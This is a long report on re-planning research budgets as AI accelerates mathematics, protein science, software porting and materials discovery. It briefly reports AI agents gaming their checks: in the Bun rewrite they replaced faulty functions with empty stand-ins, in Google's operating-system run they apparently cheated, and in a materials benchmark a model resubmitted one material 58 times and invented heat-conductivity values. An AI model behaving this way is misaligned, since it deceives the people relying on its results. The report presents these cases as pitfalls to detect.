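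By September 2026 the grant had run for about two of its five years. If spending was even, about £600,000 was left. EPSRC's decision is whether contributions to Mathlib and a readable account of the modern proof are worth that much, and whether the team could now do more with the same money. The £400,000 already spent is irrelevant to that decision.

### What the 11 days cost

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. Anthropic has not published the cost, but it reports that the run produced about six billion output tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes. The run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.1's price as $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens, the text the model reads.

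6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000

At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, that is about £230,000, or a little under a quarter of the grant. The Next Web made the same calculation and rightly called it an illustration.

The largest omission is the cost of input. Agents keep rereading files and one another's work, so they usually read far more than they write. If they read 20 tokens for each one they wrote, the input would add $1.2 million at $10 per million tokens, making the total larger than Buzzard's grant. But providers charge much less for text that a model has recently read. At Fable 5.2's rate of $0.20 per million for such text, the input would add only $24,000. The full bill at list prices could therefore range from about $320,000 to $1.5 million.

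The estimate also leaves out the failed attempts, the computers that checked the code, the salaries of the people at Anthropic and Columbia, and the cost of training the model. But Anthropic pays less than its list price to run its own models, which would lower the figure. The grant also pays for the Mathlib contributions and the interactive document, which the run did not produce.

The price is falling in any case. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the September price of $50, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported.

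### Solving problems and understanding them

The Fermat run checked a proof that mathematicians already had. A few days after Anthropic announced that result, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and a colleague at Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

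Plans in mathematics are unusually likely to be overtaken because AI can speed up almost all the work. By October, the Bengaluru mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali was saying that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, fears that some young researchers will lose years of work, Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

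On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which is reproduced in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can now produce a solution without doing this later work.

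A proof's existence may not by itself make a plan to study the same problem obsolete. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that their proofs are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Someone has to work through these proofs before others can use the ideas. Cohn compares this with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a major problem in number theory. Even if that proof is correct, he says, it has had little influence because other mathematicians could not follow it.

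Slow human work also has useful by-products. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao lists the expertise people build, the new questions they come across and the dead ends they record.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answers the declaration by arguing that understanding has always been selective. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood, so building on machine-checked proofs only adds to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but finds it strange that mathematicians blame machines for being good at producing output when their own institutions reward it.

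Nguyen's point holds for a plan that needs a theorem only as a step towards something else. An engineer who needs to know that a method always gives the right answer can take a checked proof and move on. A checked proof does not help much when the plan was meant to train people who can extend the theory. Doğan's criticism matters to anyone defending an overtaken project, because a reviewer will reasonably conclude that nothing is left if the plan lists only theorems as its deliverables.

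"Understanding" can also be used to justify continuing any project. A team that gives this reason should therefore say who will understand what, and how others could tell. For example, the team might promise that within two years a lecturer will be able to teach the proof to graduate students in one term, or that three other groups will be using the new definitions. A funder can check both promises, and can compare the project's cost with that of asking an AI model for the same explanation.

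When AI overtakes a doctoral project, how much value is left depends on the project's purpose. As the medallists say, supervisors often choose a problem mainly to develop the student's skills. If AI solves it in the second year, the student can still learn from working through the solution, perhaps faster than without it. But examiners and hiring committees expect new results, so the student will probably need a new question, perhaps one that the AI's proof has opened up.

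### Protein structures and AlphaFold

The US Protein Structure Initiative ended before AI achieved the initiative's long-term goal, and its results helped train the AI that did. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. NIH started the initiative in 2000 and spent several hundred million dollars on it. The long-term goal was to make the shapes of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. Laboratories would find the shapes of a few members of each protein family by experiment, then use computers to predict the rest by comparison.

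The laboratories determined several thousand structures and put them in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Critics complained that few biologists were studying many of these proteins. NIH ended the programme in 2015, well short of its long-term aim.

Five years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments could measure them. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which was close to what the initiative had set out to make possible. DeepMind had trained the model on structures released in the Protein Data Bank up to April 2018, when the archive held roughly 140,000. The archive's managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, which puts the cost of replacing the training data at around $14 billion.

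A reviewer in 2015 who judged the initiative by how many biologists had wanted each structure would have called it poor value. But the unpopular proteins were useful as training data because they were unlike those already in the archive. The initiative still may not have been worth its cost, since it supplied only a few percent of the archive and AlphaFold might have worked without it. The case for the archive as a whole is much stronger, because DeepMind could not have trained AlphaFold without a large collection of measured structures. If funders had stopped paying for experiments in 2000 because they expected computers to take over, they would have delayed AlphaFold.

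AlphaFold has made some planned experiments no longer worth the time and money. A laboratory that planned to spend a year determining the shape of an ordinary protein should first look at AlphaFold's prediction and its confidence score for each part. Experiments are still needed where confidence is low or where small errors matter, as they often do in designing a drug to fit a protein.

Mathlib and the Protein Data Bank were useful to AI because they are public, they use a standard format, and people had checked their contents. Before dropping slow work that AI seems about to overtake, a planner should ask whether a faster method would need the work's output. In the kidney study, another group might find the warning signs first, but three years of repeated blood tests from the same 300 patients would still be useful for training and testing a model that predicts kidney failure.

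## Plans to build or rewrite scientific software

Scientific programs often stay in use for decades, while the computers that run them change every few years. Moving a program to a new kind of computer or a new programming language is called porting, and laboratories have planned large ports as multi-year projects with their own staff and budgets. In 2026, several software teams used AI agents to do jobs of similar size in days or months. Planners have to decide how much of that speed will carry over to scientific simulations, such as models of rivers or stars.

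### Porting before AI agents

The US Department of Energy paid for the largest effort of this kind, the Exascale Computing Project, which ran for seven years from 2016. It prepared scientific software for computers that can do a billion billion calculations a second. These machines get most of their speed from graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, and most older programs needed major changes to use them. The project cost $1.8 billion and involved about a thousand people, or roughly $260,000 per person per year, although some people worked on it part-time and some of the money went to hardware companies.

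In the same years, the department's laboratories rewrote the atmosphere part of their climate model, E3SM, in C++. The original was in Fortran, a 1950s language that many scientific programs still use. In 2019 the developers published a C++ version of the part that calculates how air moves, and in 2023 the whole model ran on Frontier, the first exascale computer. They worked piece by piece and checked that many of the C++ pieces gave exactly the same numbers as the Fortran.

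A planner who followed GAO's advice and used these projects to estimate a new port would have allowed for several years and a team of specialists who knew both the science and the hardware.

### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite it from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had about 535,000 lines and the rewrite took 11 days. Sumner thinks that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per original line.

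Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its release. But outsiders could check part of his account. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which suggests that the company was already running the new Bun on its users' computers.

Sumner and Claude first spent three hours deciding how to translate each common pattern. Claude turned these decisions into a written guide, and the agents tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and another corrected them. When the agents first tried to build the whole program, it had about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins,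 so Sumner had the reviewing agents reject such stand-ins.

The agents could correct their own mistakes because Bun already had an unusually good set of tests. The tests were written in TypeScript, and they worked whatever language Bun itself was written in. On Linux alone, more than 60,000 tests made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the port when every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

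Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and two of them would worry people who run simulations. In one, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the step ran during development but not in the version users received. In the other, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Only large projects reached that limit. A scientific program could have a similar limit on its grid size, and tests on small problems would not find it.

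Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, but more checking followed, including eleven rounds of security review. According to Willison, the latest regular release of Bun on 19 July, 66 days later, was still the old version, though people could try the new one as a preview. A planner who schedules only the 11 days will therefore leave out most of the time between starting the port and releasing it to ordinary users.

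### GitHub's Copilot runtime: 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks

GitHub took a slower route in rewriting the Copilot runtime, the program that does the work of its AI coding assistant. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the new version has 800,000 lines of Rust and says that a rewrite this large was not affordable before agents. The AI use cost about $120,000, or 15 cents per line.

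GitHub replaced the old program in stages and made the old and new parts work together. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took 128 pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes that others can review before accepting. GitHub kept releasing new versions of Copilot throughout. Each batch could go through automated tests and human review while most of the program stayed the same, so faults were easier to trace. This approach suits a laboratory whose researchers need the program every day.

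Stephen Toub led the port of the Copilot runtime to Rust, which GitHub advertised as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), his teammates also reviewed the work and built the connections that let other software use the new runtime. Nobody read all 800,000 lines of code. A budget based on GitHub's description would leave out the reviewers, who will be the hardest people for a planner to replace.

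In a job advertisement, Microsoft set out a similar ambition, for one engineer to replace a million lines of its old C and C++ code in a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines in months. Sumner has since reached about the rate Microsoft wanted, with roughly a million new lines in 11 days. But the warning still applies to most old programs, which don't come with 1.4 million checks.

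### Proofs in place of tests

Tests only cover the cases that someone thought to try. Formal verification proves that a program has a certain property for every input within stated limits. It used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, explains how. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned the tests into exact mathematical statements of what should never happen, then wrote proofs for 239 entry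 points, the places where other software calls a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

This isn't directly comparable with the 20 person-years for seL4, because seL4's developers proved that the kernel follows its specification. Most of the new proofs are only about crashes, and a library that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. The new guarantees also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Still, even limited proofs used to take too much work for most of these libraries, so a plan for widely used numerical software can now consider including some.

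In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that AI is well suited to this work because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model tries again. The hard part becomes stating the right property to prove. Theorem avoided that step in *lf-lean*, a project to translate 1,276 statements from one proof language to another, by using software that worked out from the original text what any correct translation must satisfy. AI models then translated 97% of the statements unaided, people spent about two days on the six hardest, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimated that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months.

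Without such an automatic standard, mistakes can last longer. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at the software firm Galois describes using Claude in 2025 to formalise one of their own old papers. Most errors were easy to fix, but occasionally the agent misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its notes and relied on them later. Finding these errors took so long that the researcher thought doing the work by hand would probably have been faster. Models have improved greatly since then, as the Fermat formalisation showed. But more than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, which an expert would still have had to check by hand.

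A proof that a program is correct also depends on the software that runs the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a common data-compression tool, and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

### Why scientific code is harder to check

None of these programs simulates anything physical. Most of what Bun does has one right output, but a simulation's output is an approximation, so two correct versions can give different results.

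Computers normally round numbers to about 16 significant digits. If a program adds 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. A graphics processor adds numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so a faithful port can give slightly different results. In a weather simulation, these differences grow until two runs show different storms, so the team has to check the port by running each version many times and comparing averages and extremes.

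Tests therefore need a tolerance, meaning the largest difference that still counts as a pass. A tolerance that is too tight will fail good code, and one that is too loose can miss an error that builds up slowly. For example, a ported ocean model that loses 0.001% of its water each simulated day will pass a one-day test with a tolerance of 0.01%, but after ten simulated years it will have lost about 3.6% of its water. Only someone who knows what the model is for can choose a sensible tolerance, and the team may have to write tests that cover long simulated periods from scratch.

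AI agents find more faults when people state the rules a program should obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on a trial in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model 21 known bugs to find in four widely used programs. Each was a logic bug, in which a program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules. Claude found 11 by reviewing the code unaided and 20 when researchers supplied the broken rule. Newer models need less help, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 unaided, though some models could recall many of the older bugs from training. Scientists know many rules of this kind, for example that water must not vanish or that a concentration cannot be negative, and writing them down is worth a week of an expert's time.

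A port can match the old program perfectly and still be wrong, because the old program may be wrong. When the agents translated Bun, they copied an old counting mistake, and the new version made it easier to trigger. Comparing old and new results will not find a mistake that both versions share, so the team also has to compare the simulation with measurements, some of which may take years to collect.

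Validation also needs computer time. Using most of the Frontier supercomputer, the new E3SM atmosphere model simulated a little over a year of weather per day. At that speed, a thirty-year run would take more than three weeks, no matter how quickly the code was written.

**Speed.** Scientists often port a program to make it faster, but a correct translation may not be any faster. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes how one developer translated the software that runs the OCaml language. One part was 44% slower than the original at first, and experimental features of Rust later made it 9% faster than the original. GitHub's new runtime was at least three times as fast as its old one, but the old one was written in a slower language.

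Researchers and regulators trust an old program because they know its weaknesses and have years of published results to compare with. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes a similar point about security, arguing that even formally verified code may go unused and that AI will not quickly remove organisational inertia. If a team delivers a ported model and then disbands, everyone may keep using the Fortran version.

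### More code, not many more releases

Studies of ordinary programmers also find that when coding gets faster, the whole process speeds up by much less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not obviously bad, but weaker evidence about scientific software, where a wrong result may look reasonable for years before anyone notices it.

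Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The stage formula offers a rough explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would come 1.3 times as fast only if coding had been about 36% of the work, with the rest spent deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and preparing the release. This estimate is loose because activity is not the same as speed, but it is useful for checking a plan. A planner who pays for working software should start from the 30% and apply the larger figure only to time spent writing code.

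The 30% is an average over many kinds of software, and Sumner's result was far above it. Porting a program involves almost none of the other work if there is a complete set of tests and the program's behavior doesn't change. Writing a new simulation program involves a lot of it, because the team has no old version to compare with and must first decide which equations to solve and how accurately. Researchers should therefore expect a smaller saving when building a program from scratch than when porting one.

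### When the company that sells the AI describes the result

Anthropic, GitHub and Google all sell coding agents, and most of the impressive figures come from the companies' own reports, each about a single job. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found several gaps in this account in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so Google added safeguards and started again. Google did not check whether the agents had copied existing code, although small operating systems are a common student project with many public examples. It released neither the code nor the records of the run.

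Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless warn against dismissing such reports as publicity. They credit Google with publishing the cost, and see the project as more evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. A planner can use these figures as examples of what is possible when a project goes well, but basing a speed assumption on one also requires knowing how many attempts failed, how much time people spent preparing and checking, and what the agents could compare their work with. Sumner reported more of this than most, including the false starts and the faults, but nobody knows how many teams tried a similar port in 2026 and gave up without reporting it.

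### Re-costing a five-year port

A hypothetical university group maintains a 200,000-line Fortran program that water companies and regulators rely on to predict how pollution spreads through groundwater. In 2024 the group planned to port it to C++ over five years so that it could run on graphics processors, budgeting $200,000 per staff-year. At the end of 2026, before starting the port, the group reviews the budget again.

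| Budget line | 2024 plan | New plan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tool that converts Fortran to C++ automatically | $200,000 | $0 | Cancel |
| Translate the code | $1,800,000 | $300,000 | Shrink |
| Track down differences from the old program | $800,000 | $400,000 | Shrink |
| Tune for graphics processors | $600,000 | $200,000 | Shrink |
| Keep the old program working meanwhile | $400,000 | $300,000 | Shrink |
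| Write tests and collect reference results | $200,000 | $600,000 | Enlarge |
| Validate against field measurements | $500,000 | $800,000 | Enlarge |
| Documentation, training and support for users | $300,000 | $500,000 | Enlarge |
| Computer time | $200,000 | $300,000 | Enlarge |
| AI use | $0 | $200,000 | Add |
| Maintain the new program to the end of year five | $0 | $400,000 | Add |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $4,000,000 | |

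The group drops the conversion tool from its plan because agents can now do that job. It cuts its estimate for translation to a sixth of the old cost. That is cautious compared with Sumner's result, because the group's program has few tests and some parts that nobody alive fully understands. The estimated cost of tracking down differences between the two versions only halves, because someone who knows the science still has to decide whether each one comes from rounding, a mistake in the port or a mistake in the Fortran.

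At Bun's 31 cents a line, translating 200,000 lines would cost about $62,000 in AI use. The group budgets about three times that to cover failed runs, help with writing tests and tuning, and later maintenance.

The group triples its budget for tests because the agents' speed depends on them. It wants reference results for both large and small problems, and runs long enough to reveal a slow leak. It also plans to validate the program at more field sites, which it would have cut first if the old budget had run short. The maintenance budget pays for people who understand the new code, since nobody on the group's staff wrote its 200,000 lines.

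| Stage | 2024 plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reference results | 6 months | 9 months |
| Translation and matching | 30 months | 9 months |
| Tuning | 6 months | 3 months |
| Validation | 12 months | 12 months |
| Users run both versions side by side | 6 months | 12 months |
| Total | 60 months | 45 months |

Translation and matching go more than three times as fast, but the whole port still takes three-quarters of its old time. Without the extra time for testing and handover, it would take 36 months, nine fewer, though the group would risk delivering a program that its users don't trust.

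This order also lets the group use the best agents available when translation starts in month 10, after the tests are ready. The group doesn't need to delay the project, because it would need the first nine months of work under any forecast.

Before cutting $1.5 million from the translation line, the group should port one part of the program, perhaps 5,000 lines. The AI use would cost about $1,600 at Bun's rate, and the trial would take a few weeks of staff time, mostly on tests. If the new part matches the old one except for differences an expert can explain in a few days, the new budget is reasonable. If the expert needs a month, explaining the differences across the whole program would take more than three years at the same rate, and the group should move money back to the translation line.

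## Plans to discover new materials

A team that designs a new alloy or battery material has to make a sample, test it, and then learn to produce it by the tonne, whereas a team that ports a program can run it within minutes of finishing. Getting a new material from idea to product can take more than ten years, according to *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026). So far AI has mostly shortened the early work that comes before the laboratory.

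### From idea to product

A project usually starts when a chemist proposes a compound by choosing elements, their proportions and an arrangement of the atoms that should give a desired property, such as carrying heat well. Chemists used to do this mostly by altering compounds they already knew. A generative model can now propose thousands of compounds in a day. With Microsoft's MatterGen, for example, the user specifies the property and the model generates crystals to match.

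The team then computes whether the compound would be stable. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), approximates quantum mechanics to calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. For example, a compound with an energy of −2.00 electronvolts per atom will tend to break down into a mixture that has −2.05.

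This test can mislead in both directions. Diamond fails it because graphite has slightly less energy, but diamond turns into graphite far too slowly for anyone to notice. Other compounds pass, but nobody can make them because something else forms first in the furnace.

A DFT calculation takes minutes to days. Machine-learning models trained on past calculations give a rougher answer in seconds, so a team can screen a million compounds and run DFT on only the best few thousand. Computing still holds some teams back, though. Matlantis (2025), which sells AI simulation software and so has an interest in the result, surveyed 300 US materials professionals and reports that 94% of teams had dropped at least one project in the previous year because they lacked the time or computing power to finish the simulations.

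Making a compound can take weeks or months of trying different temperatures, heating times and proportions. According to Technology Networks' *AI Model Guides Scientists Through the Synthesis of Complex Materials*, this is now often the longest step between hypothesis and use. But Joseph Krause, who runs the materials company Radical AI, told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, that the biggest bottleneck is always processing and manufacturing. The biggest bottleneck probably depends on the material. A catalyst that a factory needs by the kilogram is nearly finished once a chemist can make it reliably, but an alloy for jet engines still needs years of work.

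| Stage | Typical time for one material | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a compound | Weeks to months | Models propose thousands in a day |
| Computing its stability | Minutes to days of computer time | Seconds for a rough answer |
| Making a sample | Weeks to months | Much faster where robots can do the chemistry, little changed elsewhere |
| Measuring it | Hours for its structure, months or years for how it ages | Robots can measure overnight, but ageing takes as long as before |
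| Scaling up | Several years, often most of the total | Very little so far |

### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had found 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that about 381,000 of them would be stable. The model estimated the structures' energies. Researchers then checked the most promising ones with density functional theory (DFT) calculations and added the results to the model's training data. The company compared the discovery to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

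Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the structures and reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the structures were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the structures materials, because nobody had shown that they were useful.

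The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has tried to make such compounds. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays, and its software identifies the product and chooses the next recipe. Also in November 2023, its team reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. One of the main problems was disorder. A DFT calculation puts every atom in a fixed place, but in a furnace, similar atoms such as iron and manganese often swap places at random. The result can be a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades. The ordered and disordered versions give similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software had confused them.

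Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the team later corrected the paper, and that the A-Lab now works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The critics were right about what the robots had made, so a plan that uses this kind of laboratory needs a budget for chemists who can tell whether a product is new.

Even if all of GNoME's stable structures were real, there would be far too many to test. At the A-Lab's 2023 pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, trying each one once would take about 300 years.

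### Candidates that nobody can make yet

In 2026, a gap remained between computing new materials and making them. Discovered Materials, a start-up that uses AI to look for chip materials, gave seven models the long research task of finding an electrical insulator that conducts heat well. Such a material would let chipmakers stack memory on top of processors without overheating. A candidate had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness in simulation, and its crystal structure had to be stable.

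According to Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, the models tested found more than 500 previously unknown materials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 4.0 successful candidates per run. The company also asked for a recipe for making each material and had a language model grade the recipes using experts' criteria. Only one recipe was good enough for a reviewer to try with some hope of success. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 recipes, 65 had critical flaws and 14 could be attempted but were unlikely to work.

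The company is now trying to make the one remaining material. This is a hard case because chipmakers need thin films, which are difficult to grow. Newer models may also write better recipes. But a planner who counted candidates would have recorded 500 successes, when only one was left for a laboratory to count.

The count was also easy to inflate. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time as a larger block of the same repeating pattern, because the company's novelty check compared only the basic unit. In another, it made up the heat conductivity of 15 candidates in a row. Any plan that pays by the number of "new stable materials" should include a way to remove duplicates and recompute the values.

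A more recent search had the same problem with disorder as the A-Lab. According to *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* (2026), a Russian news report, more than 90 agents using Claude Opus 5.5 spent three days looking for materials for a new kind of computer memory. The aim was to find a semiconductor that sorts electrons by their spin, as a magnet does, but has no magnetic field of its own to disturb neighbouring memory cells.

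The agents designed one candidate from scratch, an oxide in which manganese and iron atoms alternate in a checkerboard pattern. The pattern breaks down at about 680 °C, but chemists normally make such oxides at 900–1,300 °C, so the standard methods would produce a version with the two metals scrambled.

Chemists first made the other candidate, which belongs to the same family as the pigment Prussian blue, in 1999, but they did not study it as a semiconductor for this purpose. It may be the more useful find, because there is a known recipe and the 1999 sample stayed magnetically ordered up to about 100 °C. But that sample was a powder with water in its pores, and the calculations assumed a perfect dry crystal. When the agents included water, a more accurate version of DFT predicted that the spin sorting would survive, while a faster version predicted that part of the effect would shrink by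 more than half, so someone has to make the material again and measure it.

Other groups have reported similar results at the computing stage. Zhiling Zheng, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, used AI agents to narrow 4,000 variations on a porous material down to ten that should collect water better than the best existing materials of their type. These results are only simulated so far. Zheng told WashU's news site that most laboratory chemists are more interested in making the materials. In August, Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) described agents that run a complicated type of simulation from start to finish. The main benefit is that non-specialists can run the simulations, which will also lengthen the list of candidate materials.

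Materials research has been harder for AI than mathematics in other ways too. In November, Discovered Materials offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five open problems. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the company had first let leading models work on each problem for several days, and they made little progress. The company's co-founder Advaith Sridhar pointed out that materials problems, unlike mathematical ones, rarely have a yes-or-no answer. He still expects to find an industrially useful material in less than a year. Even if he is right, production of that material will only be starting to scale up.

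### How fast self-driving laboratories work

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the results so far, robots carry it out, and instruments send the measurements back to the software. PoLARIS, which Milad Abolhasani's group built at North Carolina State University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. A chemist doing three a day would need eight weeks to run that many.

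NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes a search within a known family of lead-free crystals, each a few billionths of a metre thick. The researchers chose the ingredients and set the goal of producing the brightest possible light. The AI-powered lab, PoLARIS, then varied the amounts, temperature and reaction time, with each recipe reacting in a tiny droplet that flowed past a sensor. The 12 hours are therefore the time it took to improve a known type of material, and planners should not use them as an estimate of the time needed to discover a new type.

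Throughput differs widely between laboratories because they work with different chemistry. Rock-Torcivia reports that Radical AI can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, but people still do part of the strength testing. A powder that has to bake for hours cannot go through a droplet system, and chip insulators need yet another kind of equipment.

To estimate how fast a self-driving laboratory will work, planners need to know the time per experiment and the number of experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on the number of experiments. It uses the term acceleration factor for the number of experiments an ordinary strategy, such as random choice, needs to reach a goal, divided by the number an AI-guided strategy needs. The median in published work was 6. At that ratio, a search that would have taken 360 experiments would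 take 60, so it would finish sooner even if each experiment took as long as before.

Adesiji and colleagues also compared the best results from AI-guided and simpler searches after the same number of experiments. The advantage of AI-guided search was greatest at 10–20 experiments per variable. For a team adjusting five variables, such as three ingredients, a temperature and a time, that means 50–100 experiments. With many more, the simpler search starts to catch up. These are published successes, so a team's first attempt will probably do worse.

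The two gains multiply, which is why the reported speeds are so large. Before most of this equipment existed, Axios' *AI searches for new materials* (2022) reported on a team that found two new alloys in two to three months, after six rounds of prediction and testing, when the usual search took years. That team gained mostly from choosing better experiments, so a laboratory without robots can have part of the benefit now.

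Abolhasani argued in *Science* in August 2026 that algorithms propose hypotheses and recipes faster than laboratories can test them. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he wants laboratories to connect their robots, instruments and data so that each can learn from the others' results and repeat fewer experiments. NC State's *Prof. Abolhasani and Colleagues Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery* describes a technique from his group that collects at least ten times more data than earlier self-driving laboratories did, by changing the conditions continuously as the chemicals flow.

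AI has also begun to help researchers work out how to make a compound, a problem that faster testing does little to solve. Researchers at MIT trained a model called DiffSyn on more than 23,000 recipes from 50 years of scientific papers. Given a crystal structure, the model suggests temperatures, times and proportions for making it. The team followed one of its suggestions and made a new zeolite, a porous mineral used in catalysts, with better heat resistance.

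DiffSyn works on a class of materials with thousands of published recipes. Much less data is available for most new compounds. Chemists also rarely publish recipes that didn't work, so models have very few examples of what to avoid. Radical AI records its failed experiments for this reason.

### The figure of 44%

Rock-Torcivia's January 2026 article also cites the research-intelligence firm Cypris for the finding that AI-assisted researchers make 44% more materials discoveries, and for the prediction that AI could in some cases shorten timelines of 10–20 years to one or two. The article does not name the study behind the 44% figure.

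The number almost certainly comes from a paper that MIT had disowned eight months earlier. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that "AI-assisted researchers discover 44% more materials", which matches both the figure and the wording. The paper described a large US company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves, with teams randomly assigned to each wave. Those with the tool reportedly filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes. Such an experiment would have been the best evidence available on AI in industrial research, and people cited the paper widely.

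In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, added that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussions.

A planner should therefore give the 44% no weight, even as a rough guide. The same applies to the paper's claim that later stages of development did not fully hold back the gain. A company that believed this claim would expect extra discoveries to turn into extra products without more engineers.

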